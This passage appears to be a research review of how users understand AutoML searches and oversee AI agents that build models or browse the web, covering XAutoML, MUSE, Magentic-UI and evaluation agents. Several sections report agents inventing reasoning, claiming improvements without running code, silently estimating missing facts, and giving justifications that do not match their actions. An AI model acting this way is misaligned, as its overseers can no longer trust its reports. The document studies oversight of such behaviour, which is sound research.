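In a small user test, four developers and two evaluators of AutoML systems explored a dataset of their choice for half an hour while thinking aloud. They found inefficiencies, such as steps that filled in missing values in tables that had none. They rated the tool 82.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The same six people had told the researchers what they wanted from the tool and commented on it during development, so they were likely to find it useful.

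### What XAutoML puts on the screen

XAutoML combines displays of the search with explanations of each model. It runs inside JupyterLab, a programming environment that many data scientists already use, and reads finished runs from several AutoML systems, including auto-sklearn. It handles only classification of data in tables.

The leaderboard lists every candidate with its score, prediction time and algorithm. Selecting one opens a diagram of its pipeline and a set of cards. If the user clicks on a step in the diagram, the cards switch to showing that step's output data. In the churn example, an analyst could see that after the system filled in missing monthly charges, hundreds of customers had exactly the same charge.

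One card fits a decision tree as a global surrogate. A slider sets the maximum number of leaves, and a bar shows how closely the tree imitates the model, so the user can see how much fidelity a simpler tree loses. Other cards provide LIME explanations of single rows and a permutation ranking of the features. The hyperparameter card uses functional ANOVA to rank settings and pairs of settings. A heat map of the selected pair marks the regions that scored well, which a user could search more closely next time.

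Zöller and colleagues show how the system builds pipelines by merging them all into one graph. An algorithm matches the steps of two pipelines at the lowest total penalty for additions, deletions and substitutions, combines the matching steps, and repeats this with the next pipeline. Users can replay the growth of the graph from the first candidate to the last. New branches show that the system is searching over structures as well as algorithms, whereas if only the algorithm in each position changes, it is filling in a template. A separate chart plots the values of one hyperparameter over time, so users can tell a random search from one that narrows to a region.

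### A map of where the search has been

Users usually have to set a time limit without knowing how long their problem needs. XAutoML's map of the search space is meant to help with this. Each candidate is a dot, and similar candidates lie close together. The distance between two candidates is a sum over all hyperparameters:

$$d(\lambda', \lambda'') = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\delta_i}, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases}\dfrac{|\lambda'_i - \lambda''_i|}{\max_i - \min_i} & \text{for a number}\\[2ex] 0 \text{ if equal, } 1 \text{ if different} & \text{for a category}\end{cases}$$

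The weight $\delta_i$ is the depth of hyperparameter $i$ in the tree of choices. Suppose the algorithm is chosen at depth 1 and its settings at depth 2. If two boosted-tree candidates differ only in the maximum number of levels per tree, with values of 3 and 9 in a range from 1 to 13, they differ by half the range. Dividing by the depth of 2 gives a distance of 0.25. A boosted-tree candidate and a random forest are at least 1 apart because they differ at depth 1. The map therefore tends to group candidates first by algorithm and then by settings.

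Multidimensional scaling then places the dots on a flat surface so that the distances between them match the calculated distances as closely as possible. Background colours show the score a regression model predicts for each area.

Most AutoML systems explore widely at first and later concentrate on what has worked, so the dots should be spread evenly early in a run and form clusters later. Zöller and colleagues argue that once new dots only join existing clusters, a longer search will probably gain little.

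This reading depends on the search strategy. A random search never concentrates on anything, so its map looks unfinished however long it runs. Clusters can also mislead, because they show where the system has searched, and the best models may be elsewhere. In the ATMSeer example, the system tried extra-trees in only three of 150 trials. A map of that run could have shown neat clusters for other algorithms and almost no points in the best region.

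The depth weights are an assumption too. A learning rate deep in the tree can matter more than a choice higher up between two ways of rescaling a column. XAutoML already estimates the importance of each setting from the scores but doesn't use these estimates in the map. The researchers also didn't test whether runs with stable clusters gain less from extra time.

### One support vector machine among sixty candidates

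The fictional consultant in *XAutoML* finds top candidates within two percentage points of each other and only one pipeline with a support vector machine. Suppose the churn run ended like this:

| Algorithm | Candidates tried | Best validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 24 | 85.0% |
| Random forest | 20 | 84.8% |
| Logistic regression | 15 | 83.4% |
| Support vector machine | 1 | 83.1% |

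A gap of less than two points can be a real difference, unlike the near-tie between the boosted trees and the random forest. The support vector machine trails by 1.9 points, or 152 of the 8,000 customers. If one model is right and the other wrong for 8 per cent of customers, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 25 customers, so this gap is real. In a table with 200 rows, the same gap would be about four customers and would mean very little.

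The analyst can conclude that this support vector machine is worse than the best boosted trees, but not that the algorithm is worse in general. Support vector machines are sensitive to their settings. If one in ten settings would beat the boosted trees, a single random try has a 90 per cent chance of missing them all. With 29 tries, that chance falls below 5 per cent.

The analyst should first check why the system tried only one support vector machine. Perhaps they train slowly on this table and the time ran out. If speed isn't a reason to rule them out, the analyst should next try about 30 of them with varied settings, on the same five folds. If the best is still more than a percentage point behind the winner, the analyst can drop the algorithm. If it matches the winner, the analyst can choose between them on speed and readability. The 2,000 test customers should stay untouched until the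 analyst has made that choice. An analyst who is content with 85 per cent can stop now, but should describe the winner as the best model the system tried.

The consultant in the paper resumes the search and removes decision trees because they scored worse than the rest. Removing them makes sense only if the search had tried enough of them. On the second map, the consultant sees a cluster and stops.

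### The XAutoML user test

The 36 people from the card sort returned for the test, which took about an hour. They first saw a notebook with auto-sklearn's usual output: a text description of the best pipeline, its test loss and a curve of the training loss. They then explored the same run in XAutoML. Each person solved 16 set tasks, and those with relevant expertise received additional ones.

Participants using XAutoML solved 96.2 per cent of the tasks. All of them could tell whether the best pipeline was significantly better than the rest. The hardest task was explaining how the system searches for hyperparameters, which 83 per cent managed. Of the machine learning experts, 85 per cent could name a good range for a setting. Nobody attempted the tasks with the notebook alone, so the test does not show how much XAutoML helped.

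Participants also rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once after the notebook and once after XAutoML:

| Subject of the statement | After the notebook | After XAutoML |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how good the model is | 3.23 | 4.49 |
| I understand what the model does | 3.03 | 4.34 |
| I know enough to decide whether to use it | 2.43 | 4.26 |
| I have an idea what happened in the search | 2.74 | 3.71 |
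| I would trust a model built by AutoML | 2.77 | 4.00 |

All the increases are statistically significant, but participants always saw XAutoML second. By then they had spent more time with the run and worked through guided tasks about it. Zöller and colleagues acknowledge that simpler charts might have had the same effect.

Participants' understanding of the search improved least. The rating rose from 2.88 to 4.19 among data scientists, but only from 2.84 to 3.37 among participants with domain expertise. Some people with little knowledge of machine learning said they lacked the background to understand it, and others weren't interested.

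After using the notebook, people who knew less about machine learning tended to feel they understood the model better (correlation −0.33). When asked what the model did, they repeated the goal of the exercise. In the XAutoML study, most domain experts quickly rejected the system's recommended model after looking at the surrogate tree and the performance figures. The researchers count this as a success at spotting invalid models. They may be right, but they had not planted any faults, so there is no way to tell how many of the rejected models were invalid.

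One participant, an AutoML researcher, did find a real fault. The researcher loaded a run from a system that was supposed to return to good pipelines towards the end. In under two minutes, XAutoML's replay of the merged graph showed the system suddenly favouring very short ones. The researcher checked the code after the session and found a bug that always selected the shortest pipeline.

Many participants felt overwhelmed for roughly the first 40 minutes, but they still gave the tool a usability score of 77.5 out of 100. Most of those with machine-learning expertise saw AutoML as a way to get baselines that they could then beat by hand. Participants showed no interest in refining the search space for a second run, although this was one of the three needs the researchers had designed the tool to meet and the main purpose of ATMSeer.

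### Whether anyone chose a better model

The four user tests mostly measured whether people can read a display and whether they like it.

| Interface | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATMSeer | 13 graduate students | None | 99 of 104 factual answers correct |
| AutoAIViz | 10 data scientists | Own ratings beforehand | 139 of 160 factual answers correct |
| PipelineProfiler | 6 developers and evaluators | None | Usability 82.9 out of 100 |
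| XAutoML | 36 people with mixed backgrounds | A notebook, always first | 96.2% of tasks solved |

People have to read a display correctly to use it well, but the factual questions in the tests told them where to look. At work, a data scientist has to think of asking how many support vector machines the system tried. The evidence of better results comes from outside the main tests, where one expert got a higher score with ATMSeer, one developer improved a system, and one person found a bug. All three were AutoML specialists, and two were repairing AutoML systems, which few data scientists ever do.

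The researchers could have measured how good people's choices were with little extra work. In AutoAIViz's test, for example, each person selected a pipeline. If the team had stated beforehand how much accuracy a given reduction in disparity was worth, it could have calculated how far each choice fell short of the best available pipeline, then compared the results for people with the new display and people with only the leaderboard.

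Scoring people's work can give different results from asking how well they understand it. Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, gave 18 beginners, most of them technically trained, a guide to planning a machine-learning experiment. The participants designed better workflows afterwards, but their scores on a quiz about specific methods did not improve significantly. The study didn't involve AutoML, and the guide always came second, as XAutoML did. Still, it shows why a single rating of understanding is too coarse, since someone may grasp the overall structure of a search but be unable to judge whether its validation method suits the data.

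### What products disclose

Zöller and colleagues reviewed commercial AutoML products in 2023, including Azure Machine Learning, DataRobot and H2O.ai. Nearly all displayed feature importance or the distribution of the data. The products also showed at least the scores of all candidates, including rejected ones, and some gave more detail. They often left out information on hyperparameters, the search space and how the search worked. The researchers suspect this is because vendors design for people with no machine-learning expertise. They also found it hard to get data out of these products for further analysis.

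They place AutoGluon among the open-source systems that offer simple views of the data and features but leave out much about how the pipelines behave. Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot went further than most by exporting notebooks that contain the models it had tested and that a data scientist can read and rerun.

The review describes these products as a group and doesn't rate what each one reveals, and vendors may have added more since. In 2025, Paterakis and colleagues wrote that most explanation methods focus on a model's output and overlook the rest of the data analysis, but their criticism was about methods in general, not these products specifically. Before relying on a product, a data scientist can check whether it exports every candidate with its settings and fold scores, states which algorithms and ranges it was allowed to try, and records why the run stopped. With such an export, the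 missing displays are fairly easy to add. XAutoML needs only the fitted models, a description of the search space and a few other details, and connecting a new AutoML system to it takes about 100 lines of code.

### Human-centred AutoML and automation without intervention

*Position*, the 2024 call for human-centred AutoML, argues that the field has focused on accuracy and speed and neglected transparency, flexibility and ease of use. It criticises "press-the-button-once" systems that return a single design. Users often discover what they need only when they see intermediate results, so they can't state every goal and constraint in advance. The paper proposes that AutoML take over repetitive work, such as tuning, while people contribute knowledge of the subject and adjust the goals along the way.

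It distinguishes four things that an explanation can address: the final model, the learning algorithm, the AutoML system's choice of pipeline, and how that system performs compared with others. ATMSeer and AutoAIViz mostly cover the choice of pipeline. XAutoML also covers the final model, and PipelineProfiler also covers the comparison between systems.

The opposite aim is to remove the need for intervention. Paterakis and colleagues describe AutoML as an attempt to let people without deep expertise design and deploy models. If these users have to study histograms of hyperparameters to get a good result, AutoML has failed them. Intervening also takes valuable time, and people can steer a search towards their own prejudices.

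*Position* accepts that involving people takes time but expects combining human knowledge with automatic search to require no more resources overall, though it offers no measurements to support this. Its best argument is that a system depends more on prior knowledge when it can train fewer candidates. Human guidance is therefore valuable for a large language model that a company can train only once. It is less useful for tuning on a table like the churn data, where a system can try hundreds of candidates. The ATMSeer expert improved F1 by 0.01 to 0.02 over a typical unaided run, which may not justify an afternoon of an expert's time.

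The user tests give some support for automating the tuning. Students rarely opened the hyperparameter charts in ATMSeer, domain experts learned little about the search from XAutoML, and skilled users didn't want to refine it. *Position* also cites data scientists who doubted that strategic decisions could be automated soon. Since then, AI agents have started to rewrite data preparation on their own, as in *TabFM-Auto*.

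The case for human involvement is much stronger when the table lacks the necessary facts, such as the point at which the company fills in "final bill sent", or the number of needless phone calls it would accept to keep one customer. *Position* gives leakage as an example of what people should check for. An interface designed for this kind of involvement would present the meaning of the columns and the choice of metric to the user before the search starts. The four research interfaces concentrate on what happens afterwards.

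## User studies of AI agents that build models

The search displays built for AutoML need a system that draws candidate models from a fixed search space and logs each one in the same way. An AI agent that builds a model by writing code may leave no such record. The most relevant user test, from November 2026, had only 15 participants, from a wide mix of academic fields. Studies of other tasks show how people review an agent's work, and two larger experiments show how people respond to explanations written by language models.

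### What changes when an agent chooses the model

An AutoML user can look up which algorithms and settings the system could try, but an agent may have no such list. On the churn table, it could train a random forest, invent a feature, drop three columns, switch to boosted trees and stop when the score looks good. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 45 agents and distinguishes those that follow fixed stages from those that revise their plans as results come in. If an agent revises its plan, an analyst can count the options it tried but can't say what share of the possible options they were.

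An agent records its run as a long log of code, commands, error messages and reasoning, instead of a table with one row per candidate model. The agent may have computed two scores in the log on different rows of data or after preparing the data differently, so the analyst has to read the code before comparing them. The analyst also has a harder time judging how much luck inflated the best score, because that depends on how many candidates the agent scored, including those it discarded.

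An agent can also explain its choice in writing. SHAP plots are easy to misread, but software calculates them from the model, whereas an agent could write a convincing comparison of five models after training only one. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) lists such invented reasoning among the risks of agent-based AutoML. Its examples are agents that report improvements without running anything or claim to have seen data they never opened.

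By late 2026, agents rarely made syntax errors or crashed, even when they ran on a weaker model, according to *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026). But their results often looked complete while containing silent errors, such as questionable assumptions or badly processed data. Agents' pipelines can also score very well, as those in *TabFM-Auto* did. An analyst therefore has to watch for pipelines that run without crashing and score highly but rest on a wrong assumption. A year earlier, most agents did little to help with this. Rahman and colleagues (October 2025) found that over 90 per cent of the agents they surveyed had no explicit mechanisms for trust and safety.

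### What seven data scientists needed

Chen and colleagues first watched seven data scientists who regularly used AI tools. Each thought aloud while working on two prediction tasks, one with the machine-learning agent MLE-STAR and one with the coding assistant Cursor. In response to the participants' complaints, the researchers designed MUSE, an assistant that works alongside a data science agent and explains what the agent is doing.

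| What they needed | Voiced by | Feature in MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| To follow the work as a data science project | 5 of 7 | Summaries at five levels of detail |
| To find the steps worth reviewing | 4 of 7 | Warnings attached to individual steps |
| To say exactly where and how to change something | 4 of 7 | Dragging a step into the chat |
| To question, check or redirect the agent as it works | 4 of 7 | Suggested repairs and verification scripts |

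These data scientists had a complete record of the process but couldn't follow it, whereas the students who tried AutoML tools in 2020 had too little information about the process. One data scientist said the tool produced so much code with so little explanation that it was hard to tell whether it was cleaning data or training a model. Three of the seven relied on the tool unless a result looked wrong.

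MUSE divides the log into stages. The agent prints a marker whenever it finishes a stage, and a language model then describes that stage at five levels of detail. For data cleaning on the churn table, the top level would show only the stage's title. The second would summarise the result in a sentence or two, such as that the agent had filled in missing monthly charges. The third would list the steps in order, and the fourth would add the files, commands and settings. The fifth shows the code and its raw output. The language model can also get the summaries wrong, but a user who doubts one can check it against the code.

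A language model also checks each stage against a list of common mistakes, which the researchers developed from 20 machine-learning tasks. In their invented example, a sales manager wants to forecast demand, but the agent has deleted every row with a missing value, which removes each product's early sales history. The manager reads a warning about this and picks "Keep rows with partial history" from three suggested repairs, and MUSE passes the instruction to the agent.

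To check a result, the user highlights it and chooses from a few suggested tests. MUSE then writes and runs a script without changing the agent's files. The sales manager asks it to recalculate the model's R², the share of variation in sales that the model explains. The figure is correct, which reassures the manager, but this test only checks the agent's arithmetic. If the churn model used the leaked "final bill sent" column, recalculating its accuracy would produce the same inflated figure.

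### Fifteen people and six prediction tasks

Chen and colleagues then tested MUSE with 15 people from fields including finance, physics, architecture and computer science. Five used MUSE, and five saw only raw logs. The other five used a version of DiLLS, an earlier interface that summarises an agent's behaviour in three layers. The DiLLS group received warnings from MUSE's detector but had no buttons for repairing or verifying anything.

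Participants had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting delivery times or customer churn. A task counted as a success if the participant produced a working pipeline and the researchers found no mistakes in its data preparation, features, choice of model, training or evaluation. Everyone used the same kind of agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 for one task and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 for the other. Stronger models have since appeared, so the agent's error rates may be out of date.

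Participants succeeded in 5 of 10 tasks with raw logs and in 9 of 10 with each of the two summary interfaces, DiLLS and MUSE. Average times were 26 minutes with raw logs, 19 with DiLLS and 17 with MUSE. MUSE was significantly faster than raw logs but not significantly faster than DiLLS. The difference in success between raw logs and either interface is not significant by itself, because chance would produce one at least this large about one time in seven.

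The researchers classed six of the 15 as experts, meaning that they had more than five years of computer science training or had developed agents. The published results for each person show that the experts never failed:

| | Raw logs | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' successful tasks | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Experts' average time (minutes) | 23.0 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Novices' successful tasks | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
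| Novices' average time (minutes) | 28.3 | 19.7 | 18.7 |

Each group had only two experts, too few to establish how summaries affect professionals. The results in the table suggest that summaries mainly save experts time, while novices may need them to finish at all.

All seven failed tasks in the study lasted the full 30 minutes. The success rate may therefore reflect whether participants finished in time more than whether they noticed a flawed pipeline. Checking the agent's work more carefully also made little visible difference to success. The researchers describe three participants as "delegators" who largely trusted the agent and four as "auditors" who examined its work closely. Delegators succeeded in five of six tasks and auditors in seven of eight.

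The agent searched very little because its instructions fixed seven stages, limited it to two models and ruled out tuning. Participants never had to work out why one model had beaten dozens of others, so the test shows whether people could follow and repair a pipeline but provides little evidence about how to explain a model's selection.

### Confidence and success

Participants rated their confidence in their results from 1 to 7, and the MUSE group averaged 5.8. The paper's text gives the other two averages, 4.2 and 2.6, without labels. If it lists them in its usual order, 4.2 is for raw logs and 2.6 is for DiLLS. That would mean people with raw logs were more confident than people with DiLLS, despite succeeding about half as often. In either order, the DiLLS and MUSE groups had the same success rate but differed by at least 1.6 points in average confidence.

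DiLLS users may have had low confidence because they saw warnings they could not easily resolve. Four of the five had to switch to a separate editor to deal with the underlying problems, and one said there was no way to verify the results directly. People with raw logs saw no warnings, so they may have been confident because nobody had pointed out a problem.

MUSE users also gave far higher ratings to statements that results were easy to verify and that the system helped them trust its outputs. Group membership accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the trust ratings. But the logs record only five uses of the verification feature across the ten tasks done with MUSE, so having the feature may have reassured people who seldom used it. The study did not measure whether users' trust matched the reliability of the outputs, because participants never received a pipeline with a known fault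 to test whether they would reject it.

### Warnings with a ready fix

The detector issued 39 warnings in the DiLLS group and 36 in the MUSE group. Participants resolved an average of 0.8 warnings with DiLLS and 2.8 with MUSE, a significant difference. Both groups received the same kind of warnings, so the suggested repairs and how easy they were to apply probably account for most of the difference.

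People acted most consistently on warnings about method, mainly warnings that the agent had evaluated a model on a single split of the data instead of by cross-validation. These warnings led to seven requests for revision, and the remedy is obvious even to someone who knows nothing about the data. The researchers had instructed the agent to use a single split, so in these cases MUSE helped people correct a deliberate shortcut.

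Warnings about the meaning of the data led to only two revisions and one question, although unverified assumptions about the columns were the most common type, at 56 per cent of all warnings. A warning about "final bill sent" would be of this type, and the user can't find out when the company fills in that column by clicking a button. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents should ask users before making high-impact decisions and explain what each option would affect. They also point out that a question alone may just pass responsibility to someone who doesn't know the answer.

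Most of the warnings probably did not concern serious faults. DiLLS users left at least 31 of their 39 warnings unresolved, even if the average of 0.8 is per task rather than per person, yet nine of their ten pipelines passed the researchers' inspection. An unverified assumption can turn out to be correct, and a user who sees many such warnings has some reason to ignore the next one.

### Reviewing an agent that browses the web

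*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tests error-finding more directly, using an agent that looks up answers on websites. Employees of a large technology company reviewed the agent's work in three studies with 12 participants each. The agent's interface, Magentic-UI, lists every step along with screenshots.

In the opening study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants found the log wordy and repetitive, much as the data scientists in MUSE's first study did.

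The researchers then tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the specification. Participants used each design on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But people who missed an error often said it was because the agent's process looked reasonable. For example, a flowchart shows that the agent visited the right website, but not that it misread the price there.

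In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full log and compared this version with the ordinary interface. Each participant judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | Log with specification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time when recognising a wrong answer (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
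| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants recognised exactly as many errors with the new interface as without it. They made two more correct judgements with it because they accepted more right answers. These counts are calculated from the published averages. With the interface, participants also found errors faster, but were more confident when they missed one. The study had 12 participants, so the estimates are uncertain and the time saving could be due to chance.

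The interface shows a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reports as met. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and kept the agent's mistakes in them, so some of the ticks were wrong. This is realistic because software that relies on the agent's own account would repeat its errors. Participants liked the list of assumptions, which would also suit data science well. For example, the head of customer service could confirm or correct the entry "assumes that every column is available on the day of the prediction".

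### How software developers review agents

Data scientists who use agents read and run code, so software developers may be a closer comparison than people checking aquarium prices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they work with coding agents. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers.

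Much of the developers' oversight happened before the agent wrote any code. They set limits, such as files the agent must never delete, and drafted a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Afterwards they reviewed the result, which they found hard because they had not written the code. They also knew that an agent's stated reasons could be wrong. One developer estimated that they were wrong about 10 per cent of the time and added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know."

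Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts in these reviews. Each could miss the leak in the churn data:

| Shortcut | How it could fail on the churn table |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as an account of what it did | The plan mentions "standard features" but not the leaked column |
| Accepting code because it passes its tests | A pipeline with a leak runs correctly and passes |
| Skimming the output and the agent's summary | High accuracy looks like good news |
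| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | The analyst doesn't know when the company sends final bills |

The researchers see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. Passing tests is also better evidence in ordinary software than in model building, because a software developer can often state in advance what the program should return. Nobody knows which customers will leave, so an analyst has to test the process instead, such as by checking whether any column contains information from after the prediction date. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing their results would catch random slips, but two agents working on the same table could easily use the same leaked column.

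### Explanations that make answers more believable

Captions written by a language model for explanation plots raised people's trust, but the test included no faulty models. Two other experiments in 2026 included both correct and wrong answers, although neither involved data science.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30 per cent of which were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and the third saw only an explanation by a language model.

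| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The small differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but there was a large difference in how often people accepted wrong answers. The averages imply that people accepted about 60 per cent of wrong answers when they saw an explanation, compared with about 26 per cent with the full article and 19 per cent with the passages. Because most answers were correct, people could accept nearly all of them and still score fairly well.

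Part of this effect comes from how the researchers presented the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was right, but their prompt asked the language model to justify the answer, and its output identified wrong answers as wrong only some of the time. Users could similarly over-rely on an agent if it justifies its own pipeline when asked about it and they mistake that justification for an independent check.

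In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 125 high-school graduates in five groups of 25 judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, which writes out a "reasoning trace" before it answers.

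| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. The evidence is weaker than in the fact-checking experiment. Only people shown the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than people shown no explanation, and the difference was under four points. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

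The one-sided arguments show how little a reader can infer from a text that sounds helpful. A different language model wrote them afterwards, so they could not describe how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer. Yet in 83 per cent of cases, people said the argument helped them understand how R1 had reached it, compared with 56.5 per cent for R1's actual reasoning traces.

The researchers tested one remedy, which was to give people arguments for and against an answer. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate about seven points below the group with no explanation, although this gap could be due to chance. The researchers describe this as the only condition that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the reasoning traces did equally well by the difference in the last column. Seeing both sides made people more cautious about all answers,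 which is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

An agent could easily give arguments for and against the model it selects. For the boosted trees on the churn leaderboard, it could report that they had the lowest average error, but that they led by only 16 customers and lost to the random forest in two of five folds. It could also argue that "final bill sent" might not be known in time. But a language model can miss objections, and if it invents weak ones for every pipeline, users may learn to ignore them. Irons and colleagues also suggest presenting arguments on both sides, but they did not test this and expect it to reduce over-reliance without eliminating it.

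Data scientists can check answers more easily than the participants in either experiment could. The exam participants probably couldn't check the answers themselves, and the people who saw explanations of the animal facts had no access to the article. A data scientist can open the table, read the code and rerun the pipeline, but these checks only help if the data scientist does them, and people rarely read every line of a long log. Showing people relevant passages worked well in the fact-checking task, so an agent's interface might do better to display the few lines of code behind a claim than a paragraph justifying it.

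### Assessing decisions as well as the final score

If people can't review every step, software could review some of them. Du and colleagues reviewed 23 agent-based AutoML systems and found that all of them reported how well the final model performed, but none separately measured the quality of each decision. An evaluation based only on results would reward an agent for a bad decision that raises the score, such as using the leaked column.

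One proposal is an "evaluation agent" that reads the log of a model-building agent's finished run. It scores each decision on whether it suits the data, fits with earlier decisions, is complete, uses computing time sensibly and avoids risks such as leakage. It also checks whether the model-building agent's stated reasoning matches the evidence, tests the final model for weaknesses other than low accuracy, and estimates what would have happened if the model-building agent had decided differently.

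To test the scoring, the researchers planted 75 faults among 125 decisions on five datasets. The faults included using the outcome to construct a feature and shuffling data that should have stayed in chronological order. The system found 68 of the 75 and raised five false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.919, which was above the average of 0.895 over 500 runs. The test version used hand-written rules with simulated noise in place of a live language model, so the results don't show how well a language model would judge real decisions.

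Checking the agent's reasoning proved harder. The researchers wrote 60 short passages, 12 of them sound and the rest with one of four kinds of error. The system classified 75 per cent correctly. It recognised 11 of the 12 passages with logical contradictions, but only six of the 12 in which the stated reasoning did not match what the agent had done. That mismatch is the main problem with letting an agent explain its own work. The two simpler methods they compared it with recognised at most one of these 12 mismatches.

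A single score does not show how much a model's error grows when data are missing. In a further test, a model for house prices in California explained 86 per cent of the variation in price, but its typical error grew almost fivefold when the researchers removed 30 per cent of the values at random. AutoGluon built this model without an agent, but the same test would work equally well on an agent's pipeline.

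The researchers also estimated the effect of 45 alternative decisions, which ranged from a loss of 4.9 per cent to a gain of 8.3 per cent. Choosing a different model mattered most, with an average change of 2.7 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for data preparation. However, they simulated these changes in performance, and over 500 runs the averages were 3.6 and 2.4 per cent. Model choice still mattered more, but data preparation looked much more important than before. If this kind of explanation came from real reruns, it would be valuable because an analyst could see which of an agent's choices had affected the result.

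The planted faults made up 60 per cent of the decisions in the scoring test, far more than a competent agent would make. If only 5 per cent of 1,000 decisions were faulty, the same detection rates would produce about 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. About two-thirds of the warnings would be false, and a data scientist would have to investigate every warning to find the real faults. Du and colleagues have not yet tested their system with users, but they plan to study whether practitioners can act on its reports.
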